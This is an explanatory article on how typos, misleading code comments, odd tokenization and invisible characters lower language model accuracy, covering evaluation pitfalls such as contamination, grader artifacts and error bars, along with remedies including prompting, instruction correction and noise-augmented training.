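In a reversed version of the task, the models had to find an input that would produce a given output, and false comments raised their average score slightly. Several inputs are often correct, so a false comment can lead to a right answer by accident. For example, if the task is to find prices for which `total` returns 0, a false comment that the loop never runs might lead a model to suggest an empty list, which is correct. Lam and colleagues therefore do not count the higher scores as better understanding.

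### Meaningless noise and misleading noise

Code is useful for comparing random with meaningful noise because running a program shows whether a change has altered the task. Reasonable readers could disagree about the answer to the baker's problem with the burnt rolls, but a false comment doesn't change what a program returns, so the correct answer to a question about its output stays clear. If a model has to repair the program, the correct answer is less clear, because the comment may describe what the programmer wanted and the code may be wrong.

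The results suggest that noise in the free parts of a program, such as names and comments, does more harm when it is meaningful and false than when it is meaningless. In *CodeCrash*, neutral names removed information and lowered scores by 2 to 8 points. False comments lowered scores by 12 to 16 points, even though they left all the code and names in place. However, the amounts of noise differed, and the experiment did not test comments made of random words, so some of the harm from false comments may come from the extra text.

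A matched test could change one name at a time and keep its length the same:

| Name of the function | Kind of noise |
|---|---|
| `total` | none |
| `toatl` | misspelling |
| `qzvxk` | gibberish |
| `count` | misleading |

Each new name should replace the old one everywhere, including in the tests. If a gibberish name like `qzvxk` and a misleading name like `count` do equal harm, the model probably just lacks the information in the original name. If `count` does more harm, the model is relying on the name even where the operators contradict it. The tester can make the same comparison for comments, using a true comment, the same words in random order, and a false comment of equal length. The tester could also try several misspellings and several gibberish names for each function and report the worst-case pass rate, with repeated runs of the clean program as the baseline.

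## Checking that a measured effect is real

If a model solves 90% of clean problems and 85% of the noisy versions, the noise may have lowered its accuracy by 5 percentage points. The difference may also come from chance or from errors in marking, and the true loss may be larger if the model had memorised some of the answers. The table lists the main sources of error and the direction in which each usually shifts the measured harm.

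| Source of error | Measured harm is usually | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions in the training data | too small | new questions, or altered versions of old ones |
| A grader that misreads some replies | too small or too large | read a sample of replies by hand |
| A limit that cuts off long replies | too large | raise the limit and count cut-off replies separately |
| Dropping questions the model got wrong on clean text | too large | keep every question and run the clean text twice |
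| Clean accuracy near 100% or near guessing | too small, in points | questions of medium difficulty |
| Few questions, or one random draw of the noise | too small or too large | more questions, paired tests and several draws |

### Questions the model has seen before

A model that has memorised a problem and its answer needs only enough text to recognise the problem, so contamination makes noise look less harmful than it is. Sendyka, Cabrera and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks* with three sets of 20 problems. The first set came from an old collection of LeetCode problems. The second contained LeetCode problems published in March 2025, after all five tested models were released. The third came from MATH, a well-known set of mathematics problems from 2021.

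The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o-mini. A program added typos, deleted random words or cut off the end of the text, each at ten levels up to 1.0. The table averages the results over the models and the three kinds of damage.

| | Old LeetCode | New LeetCode | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 61% | 33% | 61% |
| Level at which accuracy halves | 0.70 ± 0.08 | 0.29 ± 0.06 | 0.19 ± 0.03 |

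At a level of 0.3, accuracy had fallen by 5% on the old LeetCode problems and by 49% on the new ones. Above 0.7, the models solved old problems in 122 of 900 attempts and never solved a new one. Four researchers who looked at damaged samples estimated that they could not understand any programming task above a level of 0.5, but they did not try to solve the tasks. All five models solved a problem of which only "Given a signed 32-bit integ" remained. The full task is to reverse the digits of the number, which nothing in the fragment suggests.

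Sendyka and colleagues also altered a well-known LeetCode problem that asks for the single median of two sorted arrays (lists of numbers). Their version asked for the median of each array and did not say that the arrays were sorted. All five models answered the original problem instead. Guessing that a question is a well-known problem may be right when the text is badly damaged, but the researchers had added no noise to this one. Another altered problem asked which of two arrays was longer. Every model solved it on clean text, but after the researchers damaged the text, three answered the median problem and the other two wrote unrelated programs.

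The MATH result is harder to interpret. Accuracy halved at a lower level of damage on MATH than on the new LeetCode problems, which might suggest that the models had not seen MATH, but they still solved some MATH problems at the highest levels of damage. Sendyka and colleagues suspect that accuracy fell earlier on MATH because the LeetCode problems were four to six times as long and so had more redundancy. They warn against comparing sets that differ in length and style, and add that three sets are too few to make the halving point a reliable test for contamination.

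A surprising answer doesn't always come from memory. In one of their examples, Gemini was given only "Is *f*(*x*) = 3^(*x*² − 3)" from a MATH problem and correctly answered "even". It could have worked this out without remembering the problem, just from knowing that such questions usually ask whether a function is even or odd.

A tester can check for memorised problems before adding noise. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and gave the right answer to 53.6%. The corresponding figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newly released set, the Qwen model completed none of the problems and answered 2.0% correctly. For this model, a noise test on MATH-500 would largely measure how well it can recall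 memorised problems from noisy text.

This check raises false alarms when the end of a problem is easy to guess. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, ran it on seven models with recent competition problems. Given the first 80% of the text, the models completed 8.6% of the problems exactly, often because only a stock phrase such as "Find m+n" was missing. They still completed 6.2% exactly for a 2026 competition held after every model's release. With 40% or 60% of the text, there were no exact completions. Anand recommends showing at most 60% of a problem and leaving at least 15 words to complete.

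Passing the check doesn't prove that a model is clean. Two models that DeepSeek fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math models completed only 1.2% and 2.6% of the MATH-500 problems, even though the larger one was fine-tuned from the model that had completed 54.6%. Long reasoning can also hide contamination. According to *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026), a model that can reason at length solves both the original and the altered problems, so there is no longer a gap between its scores to show that it memorized the originals.

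The best remedy is to use problems written after the model's training, with old problems of similar length and difficulty for comparison. When new problems are unavailable, the tester can change the meaning of old ones. As *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains, a model that relies on memory tends to keep its old answer after such a change, while one that reasons should give the new answer. The paper also notes that a paraphrase may stop a model from recognising a memorised problem. Contamination then makes the noise look more harmful, the reverse of its usual effect. For code, *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) tests every problem with both its original function name and a neutral one, because a descriptive name can identify the task even when most of the text is gone.

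### An improvement that came from the grader

In a 2026 experiment, researchers added typos to BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks that combine many function calls. As the typo rate rose to 16%, which damaged about half the words in their sample text, the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus fell by 9%, while that of Claude Haiku, a smaller model, rose by 22%.

The researchers first suspected that Haiku tried harder when the text was difficult to read. That should have made its replies longer, but they became shorter. Two versions of Haiku showed the improvement, while small models from Google, OpenAI, Qwen and Llama did not. On science questions and a set of varied reasoning problems, typos lowered Haiku's accuracy, as expected.

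The apparent improvement came from the grader, the program that marked the answers. Haiku often wrote several blocks of code in one reply, and the grader ran only the last one. With more typos, Haiku switched to a single block in about 20% of cases, so the grader ran the right code more often. Once the researchers ran every block, the improvement disappeared. Changing only the grader raised Haiku's score from 31% to 53%.

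Running every block gives a reply with four programs four chances to pass, so it would be fairer to tell the model in the prompt which block the grader will run. The tester can then record what share of replies follow the format at each noise level. If that share changes, the noise may be affecting the form of the replies more than their quality.

Other settings also affect scores. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that one model scored between 74% and 80% on the same science questions, depending on the configuration. The figures come from the research group Epoch AI, whose *Why benchmarking is hard* describes how choices at every stage of a test can change the result. A tester who compares noisy scores with a clean score from someone else's leaderboard could therefore find a 6-point loss that noise didn't cause. To avoid this, the clean and noisy texts need the same prompt, settings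 and grader.

When a language model grades the replies, the results depend partly on which model is used. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that adding questions reduces the error from the choice of questions but not the error from disagreement between graders. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes the same point about prompt wording. Repeating part of the test with a second grader and a second prompt shows whether the conclusion depends on either.

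### Losses created by dropping questions

Some experiments keep only the questions that a model answers correctly on clean text. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* does this, so every model starts at 100% accuracy. This is reasonable for studying what happens inside a model when typos make it fail, but it exaggerates the loss of accuracy.

Suppose a model always solves 70 of 100 problems, never solves 10, and solves each of the other 20 half the time. It will solve about 80 in a first run on clean text. If the tester keeps only those 80 and runs the same clean text again, the model will solve about 75 of them. Accuracy appears to fall from 100% to 94%, even though no noise was added. If the tester reran all 100 problems instead, the model would also solve about 5 that it failed the first time, which would offset the 5 or so it newly failed.

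*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) has a similar bias in its main measure, which counts only answers that change from right to wrong. It uses 677 pairs of school mathematics problems that differ in people's names or number format, such as "60%" and "60 percent". Counting changes in both directions would show how much of the damage is a real loss of accuracy. In the earlier punctuation test, Llama-3-8B's changes from wrong to right offset most of its new errors.

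### Comparing prose, law, mathematics and code

Accuracy can't fall far if it is already close to zero, and it may hardly move if the questions are very easy. These floor and ceiling effects can make the same noise look mild in one field and severe in another. A simple model of test scores shows how. It gives the chance of a correct answer as

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(*a* − *d*))),

where *a* is the model's ability and *d* is the difficulty of the question. Suppose that noise lowers ability by exactly one unit in every field.

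| Questions | Clean | Noisy | Loss in points | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95.0% | 87.5% | 7.5 | 92% |
| Medium | 50.0% | 26.9% | 23.1 | 54% |
| Hard | 5.0% | 1.9% | 3.1 | 38% |

The noise affects the model in the same way in each row, but the medium questions lose the most points and the hard ones lose the largest share of their score. A tester could call either group the most fragile, depending on the measure. Very high scores are also an imprecise measure of ability. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a rough model of benchmark results to estimate ability to within 0.75 units when the score on a hard mathematics test is 50%, but only to within 4 units when the score is 95%.

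Difficulty may also explain part of the result on LeetCode problems, since the models solved 61% of the old problems on clean text but only 33% of the new ones. If ability fell in proportion to the level of damage, the formula above would give a halving point of about 0.50 for the new problems, compared with 0.70 for the old ones. The measured value was 0.29, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

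Guessing raises the minimum expected score on multiple-choice tests, so the tester should apply the correction for guessing described earlier. A longer text offers more clues for repairing a damaged word, but noise is also more likely to damage something important in it.

A fairer comparison would put the same facts into the form of each field:

| Field | Text |
|---|---|
| Prose | I ordered 6 boxes at $12 each, but I sent 2 of them back. |
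| Law | The Buyer, having received 6 Boxes and returned 2, shall pay $12 for each Box retained. |
| Mathematics | A customer buys 6 boxes at $12 each and returns 2. |
| Code | `received = 6; returned = 2; price = 12; total = (received - returned) * price` |

The question is always the final cost, and the answer is always $48. Every version should have the same answer choices, or none. The tester can pad the texts to the same number of tokens with irrelevant sentences or lines of code in the style of the field. Current models would solve these examples almost every time, so the tester should add orders and returns until clean accuracy is about 75% in all four fields. If one field is still much harder, a difference in robustness could again come from difficulty.

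The tester then applies the same operation to each text at the same token-edit distance. In one condition, the noise spares the numbers, the operators and words such as "returned". In another, it makes one number unreadable, so that "cannot tell" is the correct answer in every field. If the fields differ only in the first condition, the style of the text or its tokens must matter. If models do worse on mathematics and code than on prose in published tests but not in this one, the likely reason is that the usual mathematics and code questions depend on more exact details.

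Such short texts can show whether the form of a text changes the effect of noise, but they are a poor substitute for a real contract or program. A company that wants to know how often scanning errors will spoil its contracts still has to test its own contracts.

### How large a difference chance can produce

Even a perfect grader can't remove the uncertainty that comes from using a limited number of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from all the questions that the tester could have asked. For answers marked right or wrong, the standard error of the accuracy *p* on *n* questions is

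SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

At 90% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.09 ÷ 20), or 6.7 percentage points, with 20 questions, and 0.8 points with the 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so a 20-question test can't distinguish a model at 90% from one at 80%.

If a model answers 18 of 20 questions correctly, the usual interval runs from 77% to 103%. If it answers all 20 correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the true accuracy were certain to be 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against this method for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. It recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which stays between 0 and 100%. The Wilson interval runs from 70% to 97% for 18 correct answers out of 20, and from 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20.

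A noise test has the advantage that the same model answers the same questions twice. If *b* answers change from right to wrong and *c* change from wrong to right, accuracy falls by (*b* − *c*) ÷ *n*, and the paired standard error is

SE = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n*.

Suppose accuracy on 1,000 questions falls from 90% to 88%. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of 1.4 points, so the 2-point loss could easily be due to chance. If the model newly fails 30 questions and newly solves 10, the paired standard error is only 0.6 points, and the loss is very probably real. If the counts are 70 and 50 instead, the paired standard error is 1.1 points and the result is unclear. Two experiments can therefore report the same fall in accuracy but provide quite different evidence that it is real, and readers can't tell unless the reports give both counts.

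The same counts help determine how many questions a test needs. By Miller's formula, detecting a 3-point loss four times out of five takes about 350 questions if noise changes the correctness of 4% of the answers, and about 1,050 if it changes 12%.

Repeated runs make the estimate more precise. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) finds that in paired comparisons, a model's answers to the same question usually vary more than results vary between questions. On HumanEval, an unpaired comparison of two models needs a difference of about 11 points to be convincing. Pairing the questions reduces this to 8 points, and averaging many answers to each question reduces it to between 2 and 4.

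Testers often try to avoid this variation by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. Miller advises against this unless the service will also run at zero. A model that gets a true-or-false question right 60% of the time at its normal setting may get it right every time at zero, so the test would measure a different behaviour. A zero temperature also may not remove the variation, since *MARO* (2026) cites evidence that replies differ between runs even at settings meant to prevent this.

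Tests also need to be repeated with different noise seeds. A noise seed is the number that starts the random generator, and each seed damages different words. Ryu and colleagues' test of grading bias gave similar results with new seeds, but a smaller test may be less stable because one seed may happen to damage more numbers than another.

Testing a model on ten noisy versions of each of 100 questions provides less information than testing it on 1,000 independent questions, because a model that fails one version of a question will often fail the others. At 90% accuracy, counting the versions as separate questions gives a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, but the true figure could be as high as 3. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. The simplest solution is to average the scores across the versions of each question, then calculate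 the standard error from the 100 averages. *evalci* (2026) describes a free program that does such calculations.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adds a useful check by comparing two sets of answers from the same unchanged model. The equivalent in a noise test is to run the clean text twice and analyse the second run as if it were noisy. A significant loss in this comparison means something is wrong with the method.

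### Requiring the right answer every time

Average accuracy can also hide how often a model contradicts itself. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting objects in a picture or reversing a list. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants that rename things, reorder clauses or change the layout. Every model answered each question six times.

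The strict score is the chance that four attempts at each of the four questions, 16 in all, are all correct. If a model answers a question correctly in *c* of six attempts, the chance that four of those attempts picked at random are all correct is C(*c*, 4) ÷ C(6, 4), where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four attempts from *n*. One wrong answer in six lowers ordinary accuracy on the question to 83%, but it lowers this chance to 5 ÷ 15, or 33%. The family's score is the product of the chances for its four questions.

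| Model | One attempt | All 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models averaged 85.8% on the strict score, although each got at least 95% of single attempts right. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on one attempt and by 29.4 points on all 16. Refusals account for some of that gap, and counting them and other missing answers as correct would raise Opus to 67.4%.

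These scores would be even lower if errors were independent across attempts. At 97.8% per attempt, GPT-6.2 Astra would get all 16 attempts right only 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It did better because its errors were concentrated in a few questions it got wrong repeatedly. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never answered correctly and half from questions it answered correctly only sometimes.

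The results measure robustness to input noise only indirectly. More than half the questions include an image, and mistakes in perceiving the images account for about 73% of the wrong answers. Some variants have a different correct answer from the original. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the scores underestimate reliability on everyday requests. On families without images, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97%.

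A low strict score also does not show that a change of wording confused the model. Failing one question only weakly predicted failure on its close variants, so four unrelated questions of the same difficulty would have produced a score almost as low. Sometimes one variant was harder than the others. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which caused 78 of the family's 89 wrong answers. In about 8% of all wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved a familiar version of the puzzle instead of the one given, much as the five models answered the famous median problem.

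A noise test that requires 16 correct answers therefore also needs 16 attempts on the clean text, as with the worst-case pass rate for code.

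## How models recover damaged text and how to help them

To answer a damaged question, a model has to join unfamiliar tokens into words and work out any letters that are wrong or missing. A remedy may help with only one of these tasks, so it is useful to know which one the model is failing at.

### Words split in odd places

Zhuo and colleagues tested the first task alone by keeping every letter correct. Splitting clean school mathematics problems into single characters lowered Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 94.1% to 91.4%. In another test, they cut each word at a random point and tokenized the two halves separately, so "apple" might be cut into "app" and "le" and then tokenized as "app", "l" and "e". This lowered Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 94.1% to 93.5% and Llama-3.1-70B's from 93.6% to 93.2%. These two drops amount to about eight and five problems out of 1,319, so they could be due to chance.

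Random splits hurt weaker models more. On the 20 benchmarks of Zheng and colleagues, Qwen-2.5 kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1 kept 87.7% and OLMo-2 kept 73.1%. The ability to reply sensibly to such text appeared during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from example requests and replies. Retraining a small model in several ways showed that separating the request from the reply was essential, probably because it stops the model from copying the apparent misspellings.

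Odd token splits also lower scores more outside English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested 27 languages on six tasks. Random splits lowered the average score by 24% for Llama-3.1-8B, 11% for Qwen3-8B and 10% for Gemma-3-12B, and splitting text into single characters lowered it by 41%, 16% and 21%. Most of the loss remained when the odd split had about as many tokens as the normal one, so longer input was not the main cause. Scores fell more in languages that the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces. The finding that odd splitting is almost harmless therefore applies to strong models on English text.

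Splitting text into tokens differently from the tokenizer's default can even improve accuracy. When Zheng and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B text split into single characters, its accuracy at matching code with a description rose from 68.6% to 82.9%. Its tokenizer groups digits from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849, 207, 991 and 3. Grouping them from the right, as 8, 492, 079 and 913, raised accuracy on ten-digit addition and subtraction from 36.5% to 70.2%. Changing the split requires no training, but the user must be able to control the tokenizer.

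### Writing a clean copy first

A person given a garbled problem might write it out properly before solving it. To see whether models do the same, Zhuo and colleagues had Qwen3-30B sort its own non-thinking replies by whether they contained a correct copy of the problem, a faulty copy or none. The table gives the percentage of replies in each group.

| Noise | Correct copy | Faulty copy | No copy |
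|---|---|---|---|
| One invisible character after each character | 22.4 | 44.9 | 32.7 |
| Two invisible characters | 1.5 | 63.8 | 34.6 |
| Typos in 30% of words | 67.3 | 30.1 | 2.6 |
| Typos in all words | 16.2 | 45.6 | 38.2 |
| 30% of words shuffled | 86.0 | 13.6 | 0.4 |
| All words shuffled | 47.7 | 52.0 | 0.3 |

With one invisible character, the model solved 93% of the problems it had copied correctly, 28% of those it had copied wrongly and 33% of those it had not copied. The paper combines the first two groups and reports that the model solved 49.6% of the problems it had copied, against 33% of those it had not. This hides that the model did no better after copying a problem wrongly than after not copying it. Some problems may be easier both to copy and to solve, so these figures alone don't prove that copying helps.

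The model's sorting of its own replies is unreliable under heavy noise. When every eligible word had typos, the model judged that 16.2% of its replies contained a correct copy, but only about 3% of those replies reached the right answer. Since it solves 94% of clean problems, most of those copies were probably wrong.

### Whole words or a rule for skipping noise

Zhuo and colleagues doubt that models handle invisible characters by a rule such as skipping every second character, because models write "the" in the clean copy as one token instead of three letters. The models did so even when an example in the prompt spelled out its clean copy letter by letter.

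A copy written in normal tokens is weak evidence of how the model recovered the text, since models usually write normal tokens however the input is split. A model that skipped the noise by rule would probably also write "the" as one token. Mistakes in the copy are more informative. In the paper's example of a faulty copy, "A robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white fiber" becomes "A robot takes 2 balls of blue and a half of a red ball". Guessing whole words from partly recognised letters could turn "robe" into "robot", but skipping every second character could not. The reply then calculates 2.5 balls and changes this to 2 because the answer must be a whole number. The correct answer is 3.

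The earlier finding that the same noise does more harm in a longer text is also evidence against a fixed rule. So is the falling similarity between the model's internal representations of clean and noisy text, though this may be a symptom of the failure rather than its cause.

Zhuo and colleagues also looked at attention heads, the parts of a layer that determine how much each token draws on the others. In Qwen3-14B, some heads attended mostly to the real characters even when three invisible ones followed each one. But the model solved only 0.3% of the problems at that noise level, so attending to the real characters is evidently not enough to understand the text.

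### Evidence from inside the models

A model passes its tokens through a stack of layers, each of which updates a vector for every token. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, looked for whole words in these vectors while models read single characters. At each layer, they found the five vocabulary tokens that best matched each vector. The recovery score is

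*R* = normal tokens found ÷ all normal tokens in the text,

counting each distinct token once. The table gives the highest score in any layer and the accuracy on a set of easy science questions.

| Model | Recovery score | Accuracy, normal tokens | Change with single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | 96.8% | −3.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% | 95.6% | −2.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.9% | 88.6% | −35.8 points |

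The researchers tested whether the models used the recovered words by removing the part of each vector that pointed towards the word. Accuracy fell sharply when the removal began in the early layers but barely fell when it began in the late layers. In another test, they stopped the letters of a word from attending to one another in the first five layers, and the recovery score fell in all three models.

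This is the best evidence that models assemble letters into words and then work with the words. The importance of the early layers is less certain, because removals that began there continued through every later layer and so changed more of the model. The recovery score also does not explain why Llama lost far more accuracy than Qwen despite recovering more words. Within a model family, Yang and colleagues found that stronger early recovery was associated with greater robustness.

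All the letters in that experiment were correct and in order. In *Word Form Matters*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) scrambled the inner letters of long words to varying degrees, so that "relationship" became, for example, "relatinioshp". At each layer of three Llama models, they measured the cosine similarity between the vector of the scrambled word's last fragment and that of the intact word. The final similarity was close to 1 with a quarter of the inner letters scrambled and about 0.5 with all of them scrambled. Replacing every surrounding word with an underscore made little difference, so the models seemed to rely on the letters rather than the context.

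That result may not apply to other words. The target words had at least ten letters and kept their first and last ones, so the scrambled letters would fit few English words. Telling a scrambled "more" from a scrambled "Rome" requires context from the rest of the sentence. These models also process text from left to right, so the vector of a scrambled word cannot reflect clues that come after it.

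*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* suggests that context is more important. The models had to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" from "a young swan", after a program inserted a random letter or digit into an important word. The study looked for "typo neurons", individual units that were more active on misspelt text than on clean text. To rule out the effect of tokenization, it also compared the misspelt text with clean text split into the same number of tokens. All the models had many typo neurons in the middle layers, which combine information from the wider context. Gemma 2 had many more in its early layers, while Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 had more in their late ones.

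Switching off the top 0.5% of these neurons in Gemma-2-2B lowered accuracy with one typo from 86% to 73%, while switching off the same number of random neurons did not lower it. However, switching off the top neurons also lowered accuracy on clean text, from 100% to 84%. In all three Gemma models, clean accuracy fell at least as much as accuracy with a typo, so these neurons are not specialised in repairing typos. The evidence for "typo heads" is weaker still. In Gemma-2-27B, accuracy on misspelt text was 67% with these heads switched off, but only 33% with random heads switched off. The method also can't distinguish neurons that repair a typo from neurons that the typo has disturbed. None of this work has yet identified a part of the model that an engineer could strengthen to make it robust.

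### Asking the model to remove the noise

Prompts can encourage a model to write a clean copy. Zhuo and colleagues told models that the text contained many invisible, meaningless characters and asked them to remove these before answering. In another condition, they added one worked example. The table gives the percentage of problems the models solved without thinking.

| Model and prompt | 1 invisible character | 2 | 3 |
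|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, normal prompt | 43.4 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, told to remove noise | 66.0 | 9.5 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, one worked example | 78.8 | 20.8 | 8.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, normal prompt | 10.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, told to remove noise | 16.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, one worked example | 50.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 |

(The paper's discussion attributes the 78.8% to the thinking mode, but its results table is for the non-thinking one.)

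The gains are large at the lowest noise level. Llama attempted a clean copy in only 5% of its replies to the normal prompt, 27% when told to remove the noise, and 100% after the example, so part of its poor result in the earlier comparison came from not trying to clean the text. But prompting can't supply an ability that a model lacks. At two characters, the instruction made Qwen attempt a copy in 97% of its replies, but only 11% of all its replies contained a correct one.

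An ordinary program works better than any prompt against invisible characters, because it can delete them before the model sees them and restore the text exactly. The program should keep the ones that have a purpose, such as those that set the style of an emoji.

Typos and shuffled words have no such exact fix. Zhuo and colleagues required Qwen3-30B to write a clean copy of the damaged text in one condition and forbade it from doing so in another.

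| Noise | Normal prompt | Copy required | Copy forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos in 30% of words | 48.2 | 48.7 | 47.6 |
| Typos in 50% | 29.5 | 25.3 | 28.1 |
| Typos in 70% | 12.2 | 9.1 | 14.5 |
| 30% of words shuffled | 71.6 | 76.0 | 68.8 |
| 50% shuffled | 60.5 | 64.6 | 56.6 |
| 100% shuffled | 40.7 | 34.5 | 35.0 |

Requiring the model to write a corrected copy of the problem before solving it helped by about 4 points when up to half the words were shuffled. It made no clear difference when 30% of words had typos, and it hurt when the typos were heavier, probably because the model wrote wrong guesses into the copy and then solved the wrong problem. The clean-first method in *GSM-Noise* carries the same risk.

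### Correcting the instruction separately

Many services put the same instruction in front of every input, for example "Decide whether this review is positive or negative", so one error in it can affect every answer. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of limiting the harm from damaged instructions on three classification tasks, using Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large. The noise was adversarial, because a search program chose the most damaging edits it could find. One type changed characters and the other replaced words with similar ones. The table gives the share of accuracy lost (1 minus retained accuracy).

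| Method | Character edits | Word replacements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 17.4% |
| The model corrects the instruction | 1.6% | 13.0% |
| The same, repeated up to five times | 1.5% | 12.5% |
| A fine-tuned model corrects it repeatedly | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| Majority vote over several corrected versions | 3.7% | 13.0% |
| Training to align internal vectors | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| Replacing words to make the text more probable | 11.0% | 18.2% |

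A single round of correction removed about four fifths of the loss from character edits but only a quarter of the loss from word replacements. A misspelt word is obviously wrong and usually has one likely correction, while a replacement may look normal. The fine-tuned corrector did best on replaced words, but it may do worse on other instructions because some of its training pairs came from PromptBench, which also supplied the test instructions.

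The last method made the damage worse. It masked the words that most affected the instruction's probability, used another model to generate replacements, and kept the most probable versions. The most probable wording is evidently not always the intended one, so automatic correction is also risky for unusual names and contract terms.

Correcting a fixed instruction takes very little effort because a service has to do it only once, and a person can approve the result. Correcting every user's message adds a model call and a delay each time, and nobody checks the result.

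### Training on noisy text

Noise-augmented training adds damaged inputs to the training examples but keeps the correct answers. Tao and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models to sort news by topic and film reviews by sentiment, corrupting characters in part of the training data. Each cell gives accuracy after normal training, then after training with noise.

| Model and task | Clean | 5% of characters | 10% | 20% | 30% |
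|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, news | 67 → 68 | 68 → 65 | 67 → 69 | 62 → 67 | 46 → 59 |
| 1.5B, reviews | 90 → 87 | 85 → 83 | 79 → 77 | 71 → 68 | 57 → 62 |
| 7B, news | 76 → 72 | 78 → 73 | 76 → 73 | 76 → 71 | 61 → 66 |
| 7B, reviews | 91 → 91 | 88 → 89 | 83 → 88 | 71 → 77 | 55 → 74 |

The paper emphasises the 19-point gain in the bottom right corner. The noisy training left clean accuracy essentially unchanged, as the paper describes it, in only two of the four cases. In the other two, clean accuracy fell by 3 or 4 points, and the training helped only at the 30% level. At 5%, about four times the average error rate on a computer keyboard, three of the four models did worse. This training therefore suits text known to be badly damaged, but not ordinary messages.

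For search, Tao and colleagues trained a sentence-embedding model with character noise in half of its matching pairs. At a character noise rate of 10%, the model kept 59% of the quality it had on clean text, compared with 52% without this training. Training with a mixture of character, word and keyboard noise reduced the loss from character noise about as much and kept the model robust to deleted words. They expect spelling correction and OCR clean-up to be most valuable in search, because embedding models are more sensitive to character noise than language models are.

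The choice of measure can hide serious damage caused by training. Fine-tuning a finished model on pairs of clean and noisy text made its predictions appear more stable under noise, but its accuracy on tasks fell almost to zero. A smaller learning rate, which changes the model less at each step, preserved accuracy on clean text but gained only 5 to 8 points on film reviews.

Training on odd splits brings little extra robustness. Ghosh and Jyothi trained Qwen3-8B on English science questions, each split in up to 30 ways. Across the 27 languages, accuracy on randomly split text rose from 71.8% to 74.8%, but training on 30 copies of each question with the normal split also raised it, to 73.7%. Random splits caused a relative loss of 8.5% before training and 8.6% after the best version of the training, so most of the gain was general improvement. Training on noisy coding requests and training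 against distractors, both discussed earlier, also brought limited gains.

### Restricting the possible answers

Some noise makes a model answer in the wrong form without affecting its understanding. *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines irregular spacing in multiple-choice questions, such as an extra space after "Answer:". Gemma3-1B's score on MMLU exam questions fell to 0%. Guessing would give about 25%, so the model must have been producing replies that the grader did not accept.

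One remedy, constrained decoding, limits which tokens the model can choose. At each step, it subtracts a penalty γ from the probability of every token outside a permitted list, such as A, B, C and D. Suppose the model gives a space a probability of 0.6, "B" 0.3 and "A" 0.1. With a γ of 0.2, the space still scores highest, at 0.4. With a γ of 0.5, it falls to 0.1 and "B" scores highest. A γ of 1 lowers every unlisted token to zero or below, so any permitted token with a probability above zero scores higher. This may explain why Gemma improved sharply only at a penalty of 1.0.

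Combining the constraint with a prompt that listed the permitted answers usually gave the best results. With both, Gemma scored 39.0% on MMLU. On common-sense questions, Llama3.2-3B scored 62.1% on clean input, 34.3% on noisy input and 56.1% on noisy input with both remedies.

Restricting a model to a list of permitted answers repairs its reply but leaves the text damaged. This suits questions with few possible answers and helps little with summaries or calculations. It can also hide a failure, because a model that has understood nothing still returns a permitted answer. If a number may be unreadable, the list should include "cannot tell".

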